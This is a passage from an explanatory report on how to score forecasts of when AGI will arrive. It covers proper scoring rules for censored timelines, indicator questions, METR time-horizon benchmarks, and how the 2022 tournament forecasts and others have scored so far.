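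The CRPS depends on the cut-off even when the event comes early, because the years between the event and the cut-off still count. Organisers therefore have to fix the cut-off before they know the result. If they are unsure when observation would have stopped, Jonkers and colleagues average over the possible cut-offs, weighting them by the same probabilities for every forecaster. The log score doesn't require this averaging, which helps when nobody knows how long a forecasting project will last.

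Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, prove directly that the censored log score is proper. They subtract the expected score of the true forecast from that of a false one and split the difference into two parts. The first measures the error in the false forecast's probability that the event comes before the cut-off. The second measures the error in its timing within that period, weighted by the true probability that the event comes by then. Neither part can be negative, so no forecast has a better expected score than the true one.

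This proof doesn't cover the years after the cut-off, and no score can test forecasts for them. Jonkers and colleagues give the example of a two-year medical study, where any claim about five-year survival has to rest on extrapolation. If two people copy B's hazards for 2027 to 2031, but one gives AGI a hazard of 100% in 2032 and the other thinks it will never come, both will have B's total of 0.10 if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2031. A forecaster's total in 2031 can't confirm that their 50% for 2050 was right, although it may count against the yearly hazards they used to reach it.

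### Yearly Brier scores are proper but don't add up to one score

Some organisers will prefer the Brier score, which never exceeds 1 for a single yes-or-no forecast. They can score each yearly hazard with it and add up the results. Dawid and Musio show that this sum is proper, meaning that forecasters minimise their expected total penalty by stating their true hazards. Their argument works for any sequence of forecasts in which each is conditional on the earlier outcomes. Given that 2029 has begun without AGI, for example, a forecaster minimises their expected penalty for 2029 by stating their true hazard for that year, and this number doesn't affect the penalty for any other year.

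The sum isn't the Brier score of the longer forecast, however. The table compares four ways of scoring A and B over five years.

| | A, no event | B, no event | A, event in year three | B, event in year three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score, by year or all at once | 1.12 | 0.10 | 2.06 | 3.95 |
| Sum of yearly Brier scores | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Brier score of the five-year probability | 0.45 | 0.009 | 0.11 | 0.82 |
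| CRPS, added up at year-ends | 1.21 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 2.56 |

All four put the same forecaster ahead in each case, but they can disagree. Suppose one forecaster gives a hazard of 30% in each of two years, which leaves a 49% chance of no event, and a second gives 0% and then 45%, which leaves 55%. If neither year has an event, the second forecaster has the better log score (0.60 against 0.71, where lower is better), having given a higher probability to what happened. But the first has the better total when the yearly Brier scores are added up (0.18 against 0.20), because squaring penalises one large hazard more than two medium ones.

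Both rankings are valid because both rules are proper, and a proper rule guarantees only that forecasting the true probabilities gives the best score on average. Under the Brier score, however, splitting a year into quarters or merging five years into one period can change who is ahead. Dawid and Musio make the same point about the Hyvärinen score, another proper rule, whose comparisons change with how the data are divided, while those of the log score do not. Anyone using yearly Brier scores should choose the periods before the forecasts come in.

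Reporting an average instead of a total can also reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. *Probabilistic Forecasting with Generative Networks via Scoring Rule Minimization* (2021) proves that averaging successive proper scores keeps them proper, but only for a fixed number of forecasts, and with AGI, scoring stops when the event comes. Suppose organisers plan two years of forecasts and report the average penalty per year scored. If AGI arrives in the first year, that year's penalty counts in full, but if it doesn't, a second year joins the average and the first counts for only half. A forecaster who believes the first-year hazard is 10% then gets the best expected score by stating 18%. Organisers can remove this incentive by dividing by the planned number of years or by reporting the total.

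### Scores that prefer a false forecast

Rindt and colleagues found that a false forecast can score better than the true one on several of the measures that survival researchers use most often. They constructed three examples and chose the true distribution in each.

| Score | True forecast | False forecast | Better is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-dependent concordance | 0.541 | 0.749 | higher |
| Brier score at one date | 0.220 | 0.204 | lower |
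| Integrated Brier score | 0.032 | 0.031 | lower |
| Survival-CRPS | 3.884 | 1.646 | lower |

The censored log score gave the true forecast the best score in all three examples. Concordance measures whether a model ranks patients in the right order, so it can't be used for an event that happens only once. The Brier scores failed because the chance of losing track of a patient depended on the patient's characteristics, and the usual correction ignored this. Brier scores with that correction are proper when the chance doesn't depend on those characteristics, as when observation stops on the same calendar date for everyone.

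The survival-CRPS is more dangerous here, because it looks like a natural way to score a timeline but fails even with a fixed cut-off. If the event happens by the cut-off, the forecaster is penalized for all the probability they placed on later dates, including those after the cut-off. If it doesn't, they get no credit for the probability they placed after the cut-off. Rindt and colleagues point out that forecasters therefore do best by claiming the event is certain to happen by the cut-off. Suppose someone copies B's forecast for five years, then adds that AGI is certain to arrive the moment the fifth year ends. If AGI doesn't arrive in those five years, the copy and the original get the same score. If it arrives in year three, B's penalty is about 20 points larger, entirely because of the years after the cut-off. The copy can never score worse than B's forecast, even though its extra claim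 is absurd. The CRPS of Jonkers and colleagues avoids this problem by scoring the forecast only up to the cut-off, whether or not the event has happened.

Scorers can also go wrong by guessing the missing outcome. Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, extended the Brier score and two similar scores by spreading each unresolved case over the later periods, in proportion to the probability that the event falls in each. He proved that the extended scores are proper if these proportions are correct. But the correct proportions come from the true distribution, which forecasters are trying to estimate, so he concluded that only the simple censored log score is suitable for evaluating forecasts. Even that score is slightly inexact when observation stops partway through a period. Yearly forecasts avoid this inexactness if scorers always use 31 December as the cutoff.

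Taking the proportions from the forecast under evaluation is a shortcut that can make a false forecast score better than the true one. Jonkers and colleagues tested it on 1,000 simulated cases, comparing the true distribution with four false ones. When observation stopped at the same time for every case, which is the closest match to yearly scoring, the shortcut versions of the log score and the ranked probability score (a CRPS for separate time periods) both ranked the true forecast second. In a harder test, the event came in a middle period half the time and in the last period the other half. The false forecasts gave the middle period 5% or less and put almost all the probability on the last. The shortcut Brier score ranked the true forecast last of the five, at 0.025 against 0.018 for the best-scoring false forecast. Scores that used the Jonkers method ranked the true forecast first in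 every test.

The shortcut lets forecasters grade their own forecasts. If someone who expects AGI in the 2090s can fill in an unresolved case with their own probabilities, each year that passes without AGI counts as a partial success for their 2090s forecast, even though we have observed only that AGI didn't arrive that year.

Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022), in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, prove that the censored log score and the survival Brier score can stop being proper when some cases never have the event and observation of them never formally ends. This appears to conflict with the result from Rindt and colleagues because the two groups treat these cases differently. Zobolas and colleagues calculate the expected score from cases that end at some finite time, which leaves out the unresolved ones, while Rindt and colleagues count reaching the cut-off as a result. For example,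 suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by a certain date, and half of all possible histories never get a score because AGI never arrives. AGI then arrives by that date in 20 out of every 50 scored histories, so a forecast of 40% gets the best expected Brier score, instead of the correct 20%.

In the simulations, the log score still behaved as a proper score should, but the Brier score visibly did not at late dates. A platform creates this bias towards early dates if it leaves its AGI question open and plans to score it only when AGI arrives. Recording a score for each year that passes without AGI removes the bias.

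### Frozen and refreshed forecasts

So far A and B have kept their original numbers. Real forecasters change their minds, and organisers have to decide which version to score.

A frozen forecast is scored as its author first wrote it. For example, its hazard for 2031 is the one the author gave at the start of 2027, assuming the event had not happened before 2031. Its total is the score of the original long-range curve up to today. A refreshed forecast may change at the start of each year, so its total measures how well someone predicts one year ahead with the latest information. Both totals are proper because Dawid and Musio's argument allows each forecast to depend on everything that happened before it.

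Suppose A sees little progress and cuts the hazard from 20% to 10% after two years without AGI. If the next three years also pass without AGI, A's refreshed total is 0.76, compared with 1.12 for the frozen forecast. If AGI instead arrives in year five, the refreshed total is 2.96 and the frozen one 2.50, so the revision worsened A's score. In both cases, the refreshed total doesn't measure the quality of A's original 2027 forecast, which somebody may have used to plan a career or a research budget.

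The gap between the frozen and refreshed totals leaves out some of what a forecaster has learned, because a frozen curve can already include the update from a year without AGI. Davidson's falling hazards, for example, come from a formula, so anyone could have calculated the whole series in advance. A forecaster who learned only from the absence of AGI would therefore have identical totals. Any gap comes from other news, such as a benchmark result, or from reassessing old evidence.

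Refreshed scoring needs fixed update dates. If forecasters can revise at any time, one who raises the hazard to 99% just before a product launch will look far better than one who predicted it three years earlier. Refreshed scoring also needs a rule for missed updates. Carrying forward the forecaster's last stated number is safer than leaving out the year, which would let forecasters skip the years they find hardest to judge. Comparing one person's refreshed total with another's frozen total mostly rewards the first for having newer information.

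Yearly scoring also means that people may check the totals every year and announce a winner as soon as one seems clear. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a single check, made at a time chosen in advance. If people check repeatedly, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is greater than 5%. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) recommends confidence sequences instead, which are series of intervals designed so that the 95% coverage applies to all the checks together. These intervals are wider, so it takes more evidence to identify a winner, and yearly forecasts provide that evidence slowly.

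Organisers can keep both records with little effort by saving each year's full curve. The curve's first hazard goes into the refreshed total, and the full curve starts a new frozen record. Scoring an old forecast against a newer one, instead of against events, is a separate method with its own difficulties.

### When the event stops the record

All these scores assume that when observation ends is unrelated to when the event will happen, which statisticians call independent censoring. As Jonkers and colleagues note, this holds automatically if scorers stop on a date chosen years earlier, such as 31 December 2031. It fails if AGI itself stops the scoring.

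This is a real possibility for an event that, by definition, has a large effect on the world. A forecasting platform might close because AI has made its business worthless, and an institute might drop its panel during a political crisis about AI. In the worst case, nobody is left to record the result. Surviving records would then overrepresent eventless years. Suppose the true hazard is 20% a year and half of all arrivals stop the record before anyone scores the year. Out of 100 possible years, 80 are recorded as eventless, 10 are recorded as the year of the event, and 10 go unrecorded. Forecasters get the best average score on the recorded years by stating 11% (10 out of 90), so they have an incentive to understate the danger.

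An ambiguous ending can reverse the comparison between A and B. Suppose a platform records three years without AGI and shuts down during the fourth. The standard score treats the shutdown as ordinary censoring, and therefore as uninformative, so the record favours B by a ratio of 1.8. If the platform shut down because AGI had arrived, the correct ratio is 5.4 in favour of A, because A would have given that kind of shutdown a much higher probability than B would.

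If the platform survives all five years, by contrast, the ratio of 2.8 in favor of B is still valid. A gave five years without an arrival a 33% chance and B gave them 90%, and those numbers don't depend on whether anyone would have recorded an arrival. The problem arises when records end early and when averages include only the records that survive.

In *Position*, Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2026) show how misleading such averages can be. They used one standard type of survival model and changed only how observation ended. As they strengthened the link between the end of observation and the event, the model's true error rose from 0.09 to 0.25. They could calculate the true error because they had simulated the data. The usual scores, calculated from the incomplete data, moved further from the true error and sometimes improved as the model got worse. The bias may not cancel when two models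 are compared on the same data, because the models may depend on different assumptions about why observation ended.

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because many different links between the event and the end of observation can produce the same records. Lillelund and colleagues describe partial remedies. Researchers can assume a particular form for the link, calculate bounds, or repeat the analysis under different assumptions and report how much the answer changes. For A and B, this would mean publishing both ratios, 1.8 for B and 5.4 for A, until someone establishes why the platform closed.

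Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown, like those of the AI Futures Project, have a milder form of the same problem. Scorers would have to void any year in which governments halt development, but governments are most likely to do this when very capable systems seem close. Voiding those years would remove the ones with the highest hazards and leave mostly quieter years, in which forecasters who gave low hazards do well.

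Organisers can prevent some of this by agreeing in advance what counts as the end of the record and by asking forecasters for a separate probability that scoring will stop for a reason connected with AI. They can then score that forecast like any other, if someone is still able to calculate the score.

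## How much does one year reveal, and what else can be scored?

A gave an 80% chance that 2027 would end without AGI, and B gave 98%. If AGI doesn't arrive that year, the odds shift towards B by a factor of 98/80, or 1.225. An observer who started with even odds would go only from 50% to 55% confidence in B.

Both hazards stay constant, so each further year without AGI multiplies the odds in B's favour by 1.225 again. The total passes ten in the twelfth year, when it rises from 9.3 to 11.4. The arrival of AGI would be much stronger evidence. If it came in 2027, that one result would shift the odds tenfold towards A, because A gave it a 20% chance and B gave it 2%.

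A forecast with a higher hazard can be tested sooner. For 2027, the AI Futures Project gives 35% to 65% and LEAP gives 1.7%. If the year passes without TED-AI, AGI or a deliberate slowdown, the odds will shift towards LEAP's forecast by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2.8, which is as much as A would lose in two to five years without an event.

### The expected evidence in a year

An organiser deciding whether yearly scoring is worth the trouble needs to know how much evidence to expect before the outcome is known. Suppose the correct hazard is p and a rival forecaster states q. On average, the forecaster who states p beats the rival's log score for the year by

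D(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the two hazards are equal and positive otherwise. Tenfold odds correspond to 2.3 nats.

Suppose two forecasters give hazards of 3% and 2% for the year, and 3% is correct. The 3% forecaster scores ln(3/2), or 0.405 nats, higher than the other if AGI arrives that year, and 0.0103 nats lower if it doesn't. Weighted by the 3% and 97% chances of those outcomes, the 3% forecaster's average lead is 0.0022 nats.

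Scoring continues until AGI arrives, which takes 1/p years on average if the hazard is constant. Multiplying the expected evidence per year by 1/p gives the expected total.

| Correct hazard | Rival's hazard | Expected evidence per year | Expected wait | Expected evidence over the whole wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 0.30 nats | 5 years | 1.5 nats |
| 2% | 20% | 0.15 nats | 50 years | 7.6 nats |
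| 3% | 2% | 0.0022 nats | 33 years | 0.07 nats |
| 2% | 3% | 0.0019 nats | 50 years | 0.10 nats |

The last figure is 0.097 before rounding, so whichever of the 2% and 3% forecasters is right, the whole wait should produce less than 0.1 nats of evidence. Yet their disagreement matters, because a constant 3% chance per year from the start of 2027 gives a median in 2049, while a constant 2% gives one in 2061.

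Halving both hazards roughly halves the evidence from each year and doubles the expected wait for arrival, so the total evidence depends almost entirely on the ratio between the hazards. If transformative AI arrived immediately, that would favour the 3% forecaster by a factor of only 1.5, and the 2% forecaster would need about 225 years without arrival to reach tenfold odds. Scoring only whether transformative AI has arrived can therefore test short timelines but can hardly distinguish between long ones.

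### Indicator questions

An indicator question resolves soon, and its answer bears on when the event will come. Suppose A and B also forecast whether an AI system will match human experts on a month-long research project by the end of 2027. A's picture of AI progress makes this 70% likely and B's makes it 20% likely. The likelihood ratio works as it does for the yearly forecasts:

- If the answer is yes, the odds move towards A by 0.7/0.2, a factor of 3.5.
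- If the answer is no, they are multiplied by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, which is a factor of 2.7 towards B.

An observer who starts at even odds would raise their confidence in A to 78% after a "yes" and lower it to 27% after a "no". A single "no" favors B about as much as five years without AGI. The expected evidence is 0.58 nats if A's picture is right and 0.53 nats if B's is. The 0.53 nats is three and a half times what B could expect from a year of scoring whether AGI arrives.

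Organisers can ask dozens of these questions a year. The questions can also separate people with long timelines, as long as those people disagree about the near future. But two people with medians of 2049 and 2061 may agree about everything that will happen in 2027.

### Finding questions that would change someone's mind

Most questions on forecasting platforms are there because people find them interesting, and few were written as indicators of a later event. In *Conditional Trees*, written for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to write questions that are better indicators. The later event they chose was human extinction caused by AI before 2100, defined as AI being a proximate cause of the human population falling below 5,000. The method would also work for the arrival of AGI.

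The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability of extinction, then named events that were at least 10% likely by some earlier date, such as 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. They chose the best event, said how much it would change their probability of extinction, and repeated the exercise for two later dates. This produced a conditional tree, a diagram of possible events in which each link records how much one event changes the probability of the next. Interviewees could win $1,000 if one of their ideas became a top-rated question. A separate team turned the ideas into 75 questions with precise conditions.

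To rank the questions, the researchers calculated each one's value of information. If c is the indicator and U is the distant event,

value of information = P(c) × D(P(U given c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U given not c), P(U))

where D is the same divergence as before. This is the improvement in log score on the distant event that a forecaster expects from learning the indicator's answer. For example, a forecaster might give an indicator a 40% chance, and give AGI by 2040 a 60% chance if the indicator happens and 20% if it doesn't. Their overall probability of AGI by 2040 is then 36%, and the indicator is worth 0.084 nats.

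People who are already nearly certain can't expect to learn much from any evidence. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at one in a million must think there is at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever seeing evidence that raises that probability to 0.1%. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divided each value by the most that the forecaster could learn, which is the value of knowing the distant event's outcome. In the AGI example, this maximum is 0.653 nats, and the indicator's value is 13% of it.

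Real questions did worse. The best one averaged 6.3% of the maximum among the eight superforecasters who rated them. It asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and governments would respond ineffectually. Two popular questions from forecasting platforms, about AI-made films and chess played by language models, scored 0.00%. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

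The experts, all of whom were worried about AI, valued different questions:

| Question | Superforecasters' average | Experts' average |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems shut many people out of banking, voting, travel or housing by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI, at a cost of over $5 million, by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| AI matches human intelligence by 2050 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
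| No AGI that passes tests of alignment exists by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

Only four to six experts answered each question, so one enthusiastic answer could raise the average. For every question, at least one expert expected to learn little or nothing from the outcome. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which describes another of the institute's projects, reports a similar split. Sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views, while worried participants cared more about progress in alignment research. An organiser who wants to settle an argument therefore needs indicators that both sides accept, but the question with the highest average may matter to only one side.

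### Forecasts conditional on test results

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this approach on a question closer to AI timelines. They asked eight people with experience of AI forecasting or research, and ten superforecasters, whether the speed of AI progress would triple before 2029. They measured progress by effective compute, in which better algorithms count as extra computing power. For example, doubling the computing power and halving the amount that algorithms need would increase effective compute fourfold. The speed would count as tripled if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

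The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups then answered again on the assumption that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Both groups accepted this indicator as relevant, and meeting it would close most of the gap between them, almost entirely because the superforecasters would change their forecasts. The experts may have expected such systems anyway, or may have thought other obstacles mattered more.

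Another possible indicator, AI beating the human scores on RE-Bench, turned out to be almost useless. RE-Bench is a set of research-engineering tasks that take people about a day. Neither group would have learned much from the result, because many participants already expected it by 2027. In a made-up example, A gives a result a 95% chance and B gives it 90%. If it happens, the odds shift towards A by a factor of only 1.06. The opposite result would shift them towards B by a factor of 2, but both A and B think that is unlikely.

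The pilot also asked about extreme effects on society, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' medians were above 18% for all four outcomes, while the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' probabilities but did not close the gap. So for forecasts of transformative AI that depend on its effects, answering a question about research ability would leave most of the disagreement unresolved. METR treats all these results as suggestive because the sample was tiny and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

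### From task length to an arrival date

Some forecasters replace the stated conditional probability with a model. The usual indicator is the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers time human experts on mostly software tasks, then fit a curve showing how an AI system's success rate falls as tasks take humans longer. The horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works.

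A modeller picks the horizon that would count as the event and counts the doublings needed to reach it. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* used this method to date a "superhuman coder". It also tried a second method, which starts from the date when AI systems max out RE-Bench. Suppose the horizon is 16 hours and doubles every four months. A horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, is then seven doublings or 28 months away. It is 49 months away if the doubling time is seven months, the 2019 to 2025 average given in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

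The required horizon is largely a guess. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists among the method's "huge weaknesses" that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether the doublings should speed up, which can change the date enormously. *We need Git for AI Timelines* reports that in early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder to 18 months earlier. About half of the change came from lowering the required horizon from three years of work to one, which he said he did because a new model had impressed him.

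Changes to a forecasting model can move its forecast more than new data from the indicators does. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), improvements to the AI Futures Project's method moved its median forecast for full coding automation by three to five years between April and December 2025, more than new evidence did.

### Saturated and gamed benchmarks

An indicator can also stop measuring what it was chosen to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, and since May METR has warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on that set. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the others take. With so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis can change the estimated horizon a lot. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions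 on time horizon results* (2026) reports that leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cut the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%.

The trend is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At a four-month doubling time, an error of that size would shift an extrapolated arrival date by only about five months, but it could easily reverse the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether any system will reach a 40-hour horizon by the end of 2027.

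Equal multiples of task length aren't equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a question-writer sets thresholds by counting doublings, some questions may be much harder than others.

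METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. In one of the new tasks, AI systems had to design tests for METR's researchers. The staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Questions about tasks like this are less likely to saturate soon, but they are harder to score because they resolve on somebody's opinion.

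Developers can also train their systems on tasks that resemble a benchmark. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that this, together with the shape of the fitted curve, explains some of the trend's steadiness. Such training weakens the evidence from a "yes" but not from a "no". In the earlier example, A gave the indicator a probability of 70% and B gave it 20%. If developers have a 50% chance of passing the test through training when the real ability is missing, A should now give "yes" 85% and B should give it 60%. A "yes" then multiplies the odds in favour of A by 1.4 instead of 3.5. A "no" still multiplies them by 0.375, because a system that fails despite training for the test almost certainly lacks the ability.

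Horizons estimated from benchmark scores can be checked against AI companies' data on real research tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the two at an 80% success rate. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the internal figures are right and the doubling time stays at four months, the arrival date is about 20 months later. Naam also found that the gap is widening, which would delay it further.

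### Evidence counted twice

Two independent indicators that each favour A by a factor of 3.5 together favour A by a factor of 12.25. If the second indicator only repeats the first, the combined factor is still 3.5, and an analyst who multiplies the two will be far too confident in A.

A better AI model tends to improve on all benchmarks at once, so benchmarks provide heavily overlapping evidence. *METR Time Horizons* finds that progress on both METR's measure and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, became about twice as fast in early 2024. The speed-up is therefore less likely to come from a quirk of METR's tasks, but the index doesn't provide a separate reason to expect AGI soon. The AI Futures Project's November update compares its main model with several simple extrapolations, all of which date the Superhuman AI Researcher to between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But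 several of these rely on information from a single company, Anthropic, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

Forecasting each indicator in light of the earlier ones fixes this. If the first resolves "yes" and both A and B now give the second a 90% chance, a second "yes" rightly favors neither. Refreshed forecasts account for earlier answers automatically when the questions resolve one after another. For frozen forecasts, people have to state probabilities for combinations of answers in advance. McCaslin and colleagues asked their superforecasters to do this for four questions, which meant judging the probability of 16 combinations and the chance of extinction under each, whereas ten questions would have required 1,024 combinations.

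### The link that nobody can score yet

The forecaster gave an indicator a 40% chance of happening, and gave AGI by 2040 a 60% chance if it happened and a 20% chance if it didn't. If the indicator resolves "yes", the 40% can be scored. The 60% becomes the forecaster's new probability of AGI by 2040 and may not be scored until then, and the 20% will never be scored. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters predicted most of the 2025 benchmark results fairly well, but such scores test only forecasts of the indicators themselves, like the 40%.

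This also weakens the calculation for A and B, which assumed that only two views were possible. A third forecaster, C, might agree with A about benchmarks, and so give the indicator 70%, but agree with B about AGI, because C thinks AI systems can pass such tests and remain far from AGI. If an observer starts with 33% confidence in each forecaster, a "yes" raises A and C to only 44% each and lowers B to 12%. No number of similar indicators can raise confidence in A's short timeline above 50%, because A and C agree about all of them. Only the arrival of AGI, or an indicator on which they disagree, can separate A from C.

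The acceleration at Anthropic shows how much can depend on this link. In August 2026, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's models gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. METR's estimate then implied a speedup of at least that size, which gives the model a log score of at least 3.2 nats. A surprise that large is evidence of faster progress, but also that the model is wrong, so the simulations that Lifland and colleagues kept may be wrong about what comes next. The forecasters looked for the model's mistake and reached no firm conclusion.

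The result is also hard for outsiders to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Even people who accept the estimate can draw different conclusions from it. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. A twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power rules out the view that such shortages limit progress immediately, but they could still do so later, which he had always considered more plausible.

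It is unclear whether people are good at conditional forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues found little research on the question, and many of their participants at first contradicted themselves. For example, someone who gives an indicator a 50% chance of happening, and extinction a 10% chance if it does, must put the overall chance of extinction at 5% or higher. Software can catch such errors, but consistent answers may still be wrong. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they change their minds as much as they said they would. This would expose indicators that people called important and then ignored, but it wouldn't show whether the change they predicted was the right size.

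Organisers can shorten the unscored part by breaking it into steps. They might ask for the chance of a given coding uplift if the time horizon reaches a certain length, then the chance of an Automated Coder within two years of that uplift, then the chance of TED-AI within two years of an Automated Coder. Each answer is scored soon after the previous step happens, and A and C would have to say at which step they disagree. The step from very capable AI to large effects on the world would be scored last, and the experts and superforecasters in METR's pilot disagreed most about that step.

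## How accurate have the forecasts scored so far been?

Forecasts of AGI can so far be scored only on the years in which it did not arrive. The existing records cover indicators such as benchmark results, mathematical achievements and company revenue. Forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. But many of the errors share a cause, and some look worse than they are because of which questions resolve first.

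### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results in AI. Three are scores on MATH, a set of competition math problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages. The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

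| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Outcomes with a 10% chance sometimes happen, so any single row is weak evidence of poor forecasting, but four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence. Even if the four results always occurred together, the chance of all four could be no higher than that of the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%.

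Multiplying the ratios in the last column gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' forecasts. This assumes the four results are independent, but the same improvements in language models contributed to all of them. If the four amount to a single result, the odds are only between 2.2 to 1 and 3.7 to 1.

The experts may also have done better on AI simply because they tend to expect fast progress in their own fields. This tendency made them less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

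Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

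However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Even the median forecast did not beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule does well on such questions, but it must have failed on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose steeply.

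### What the missing correlation can show

The tournament's organisers also checked whether forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions correlated with their estimates of long-range risks, such as human extinction by 2100. The correlations were close to zero for every risk, and none was statistically significant. Accuracy on these 38 questions therefore doesn't help readers choose between high and low estimates of AI risk.

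This leaves open whether short-range skill is useful at long range. Testing that would require long-range outcomes, which don't exist yet. The correlation measures only whether accurate forecasters tend to give higher or lower estimates than others. It could be zero even if accurate forecasters were much better at judging long-range risks, for instance if their estimates clustered in the middle while everyone else's were spread out on both sides.

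Luck could also hide a real relationship between skill and views about risk. If 90% of the variation in accuracy scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as about 0.13, which would often be indistinguishable from zero in a sample of 169 people. The mix of subjects may have made this worse. People who expected fast progress scored better on the AI questions, while those who expected slow progress scored better on the climate questions, so a person's overall score may be a poor measure of their judgement of AI.

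The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the forecasts were made. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, which the experts thought 9% likely and the superforecasters 1%. The odds will shift towards the experts by a factor of 9 if he does, and towards the superforecasters by a factor of 1.09 if he doesn't.

### A Millennium Prize Problem

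In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven unsolved problems. In 2025, LEAP asked its panelists how likely AI was to solve one of them, or substantially assist in solving one, by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The experts' median forecasts were 10%, 20% and 60%.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of code long. The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization, which work on the proof checker Lean and its mathematical library, endorsed the proof a day later.

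If the proof counts as the event, the 60% forecast for 2040 gets a log score of 0.51 nats, which is better than the 0.69 for a coin toss. The score would have been the same if the proof had come in December 2040. To score the timing, we have to split the forecast into years. Starting from the beginning of 2026, a 60% chance by the end of 2040 implies a constant hazard of 5.9% a year. The event came in the first year, so the score is −ln(0.059), or 2.83 nats.

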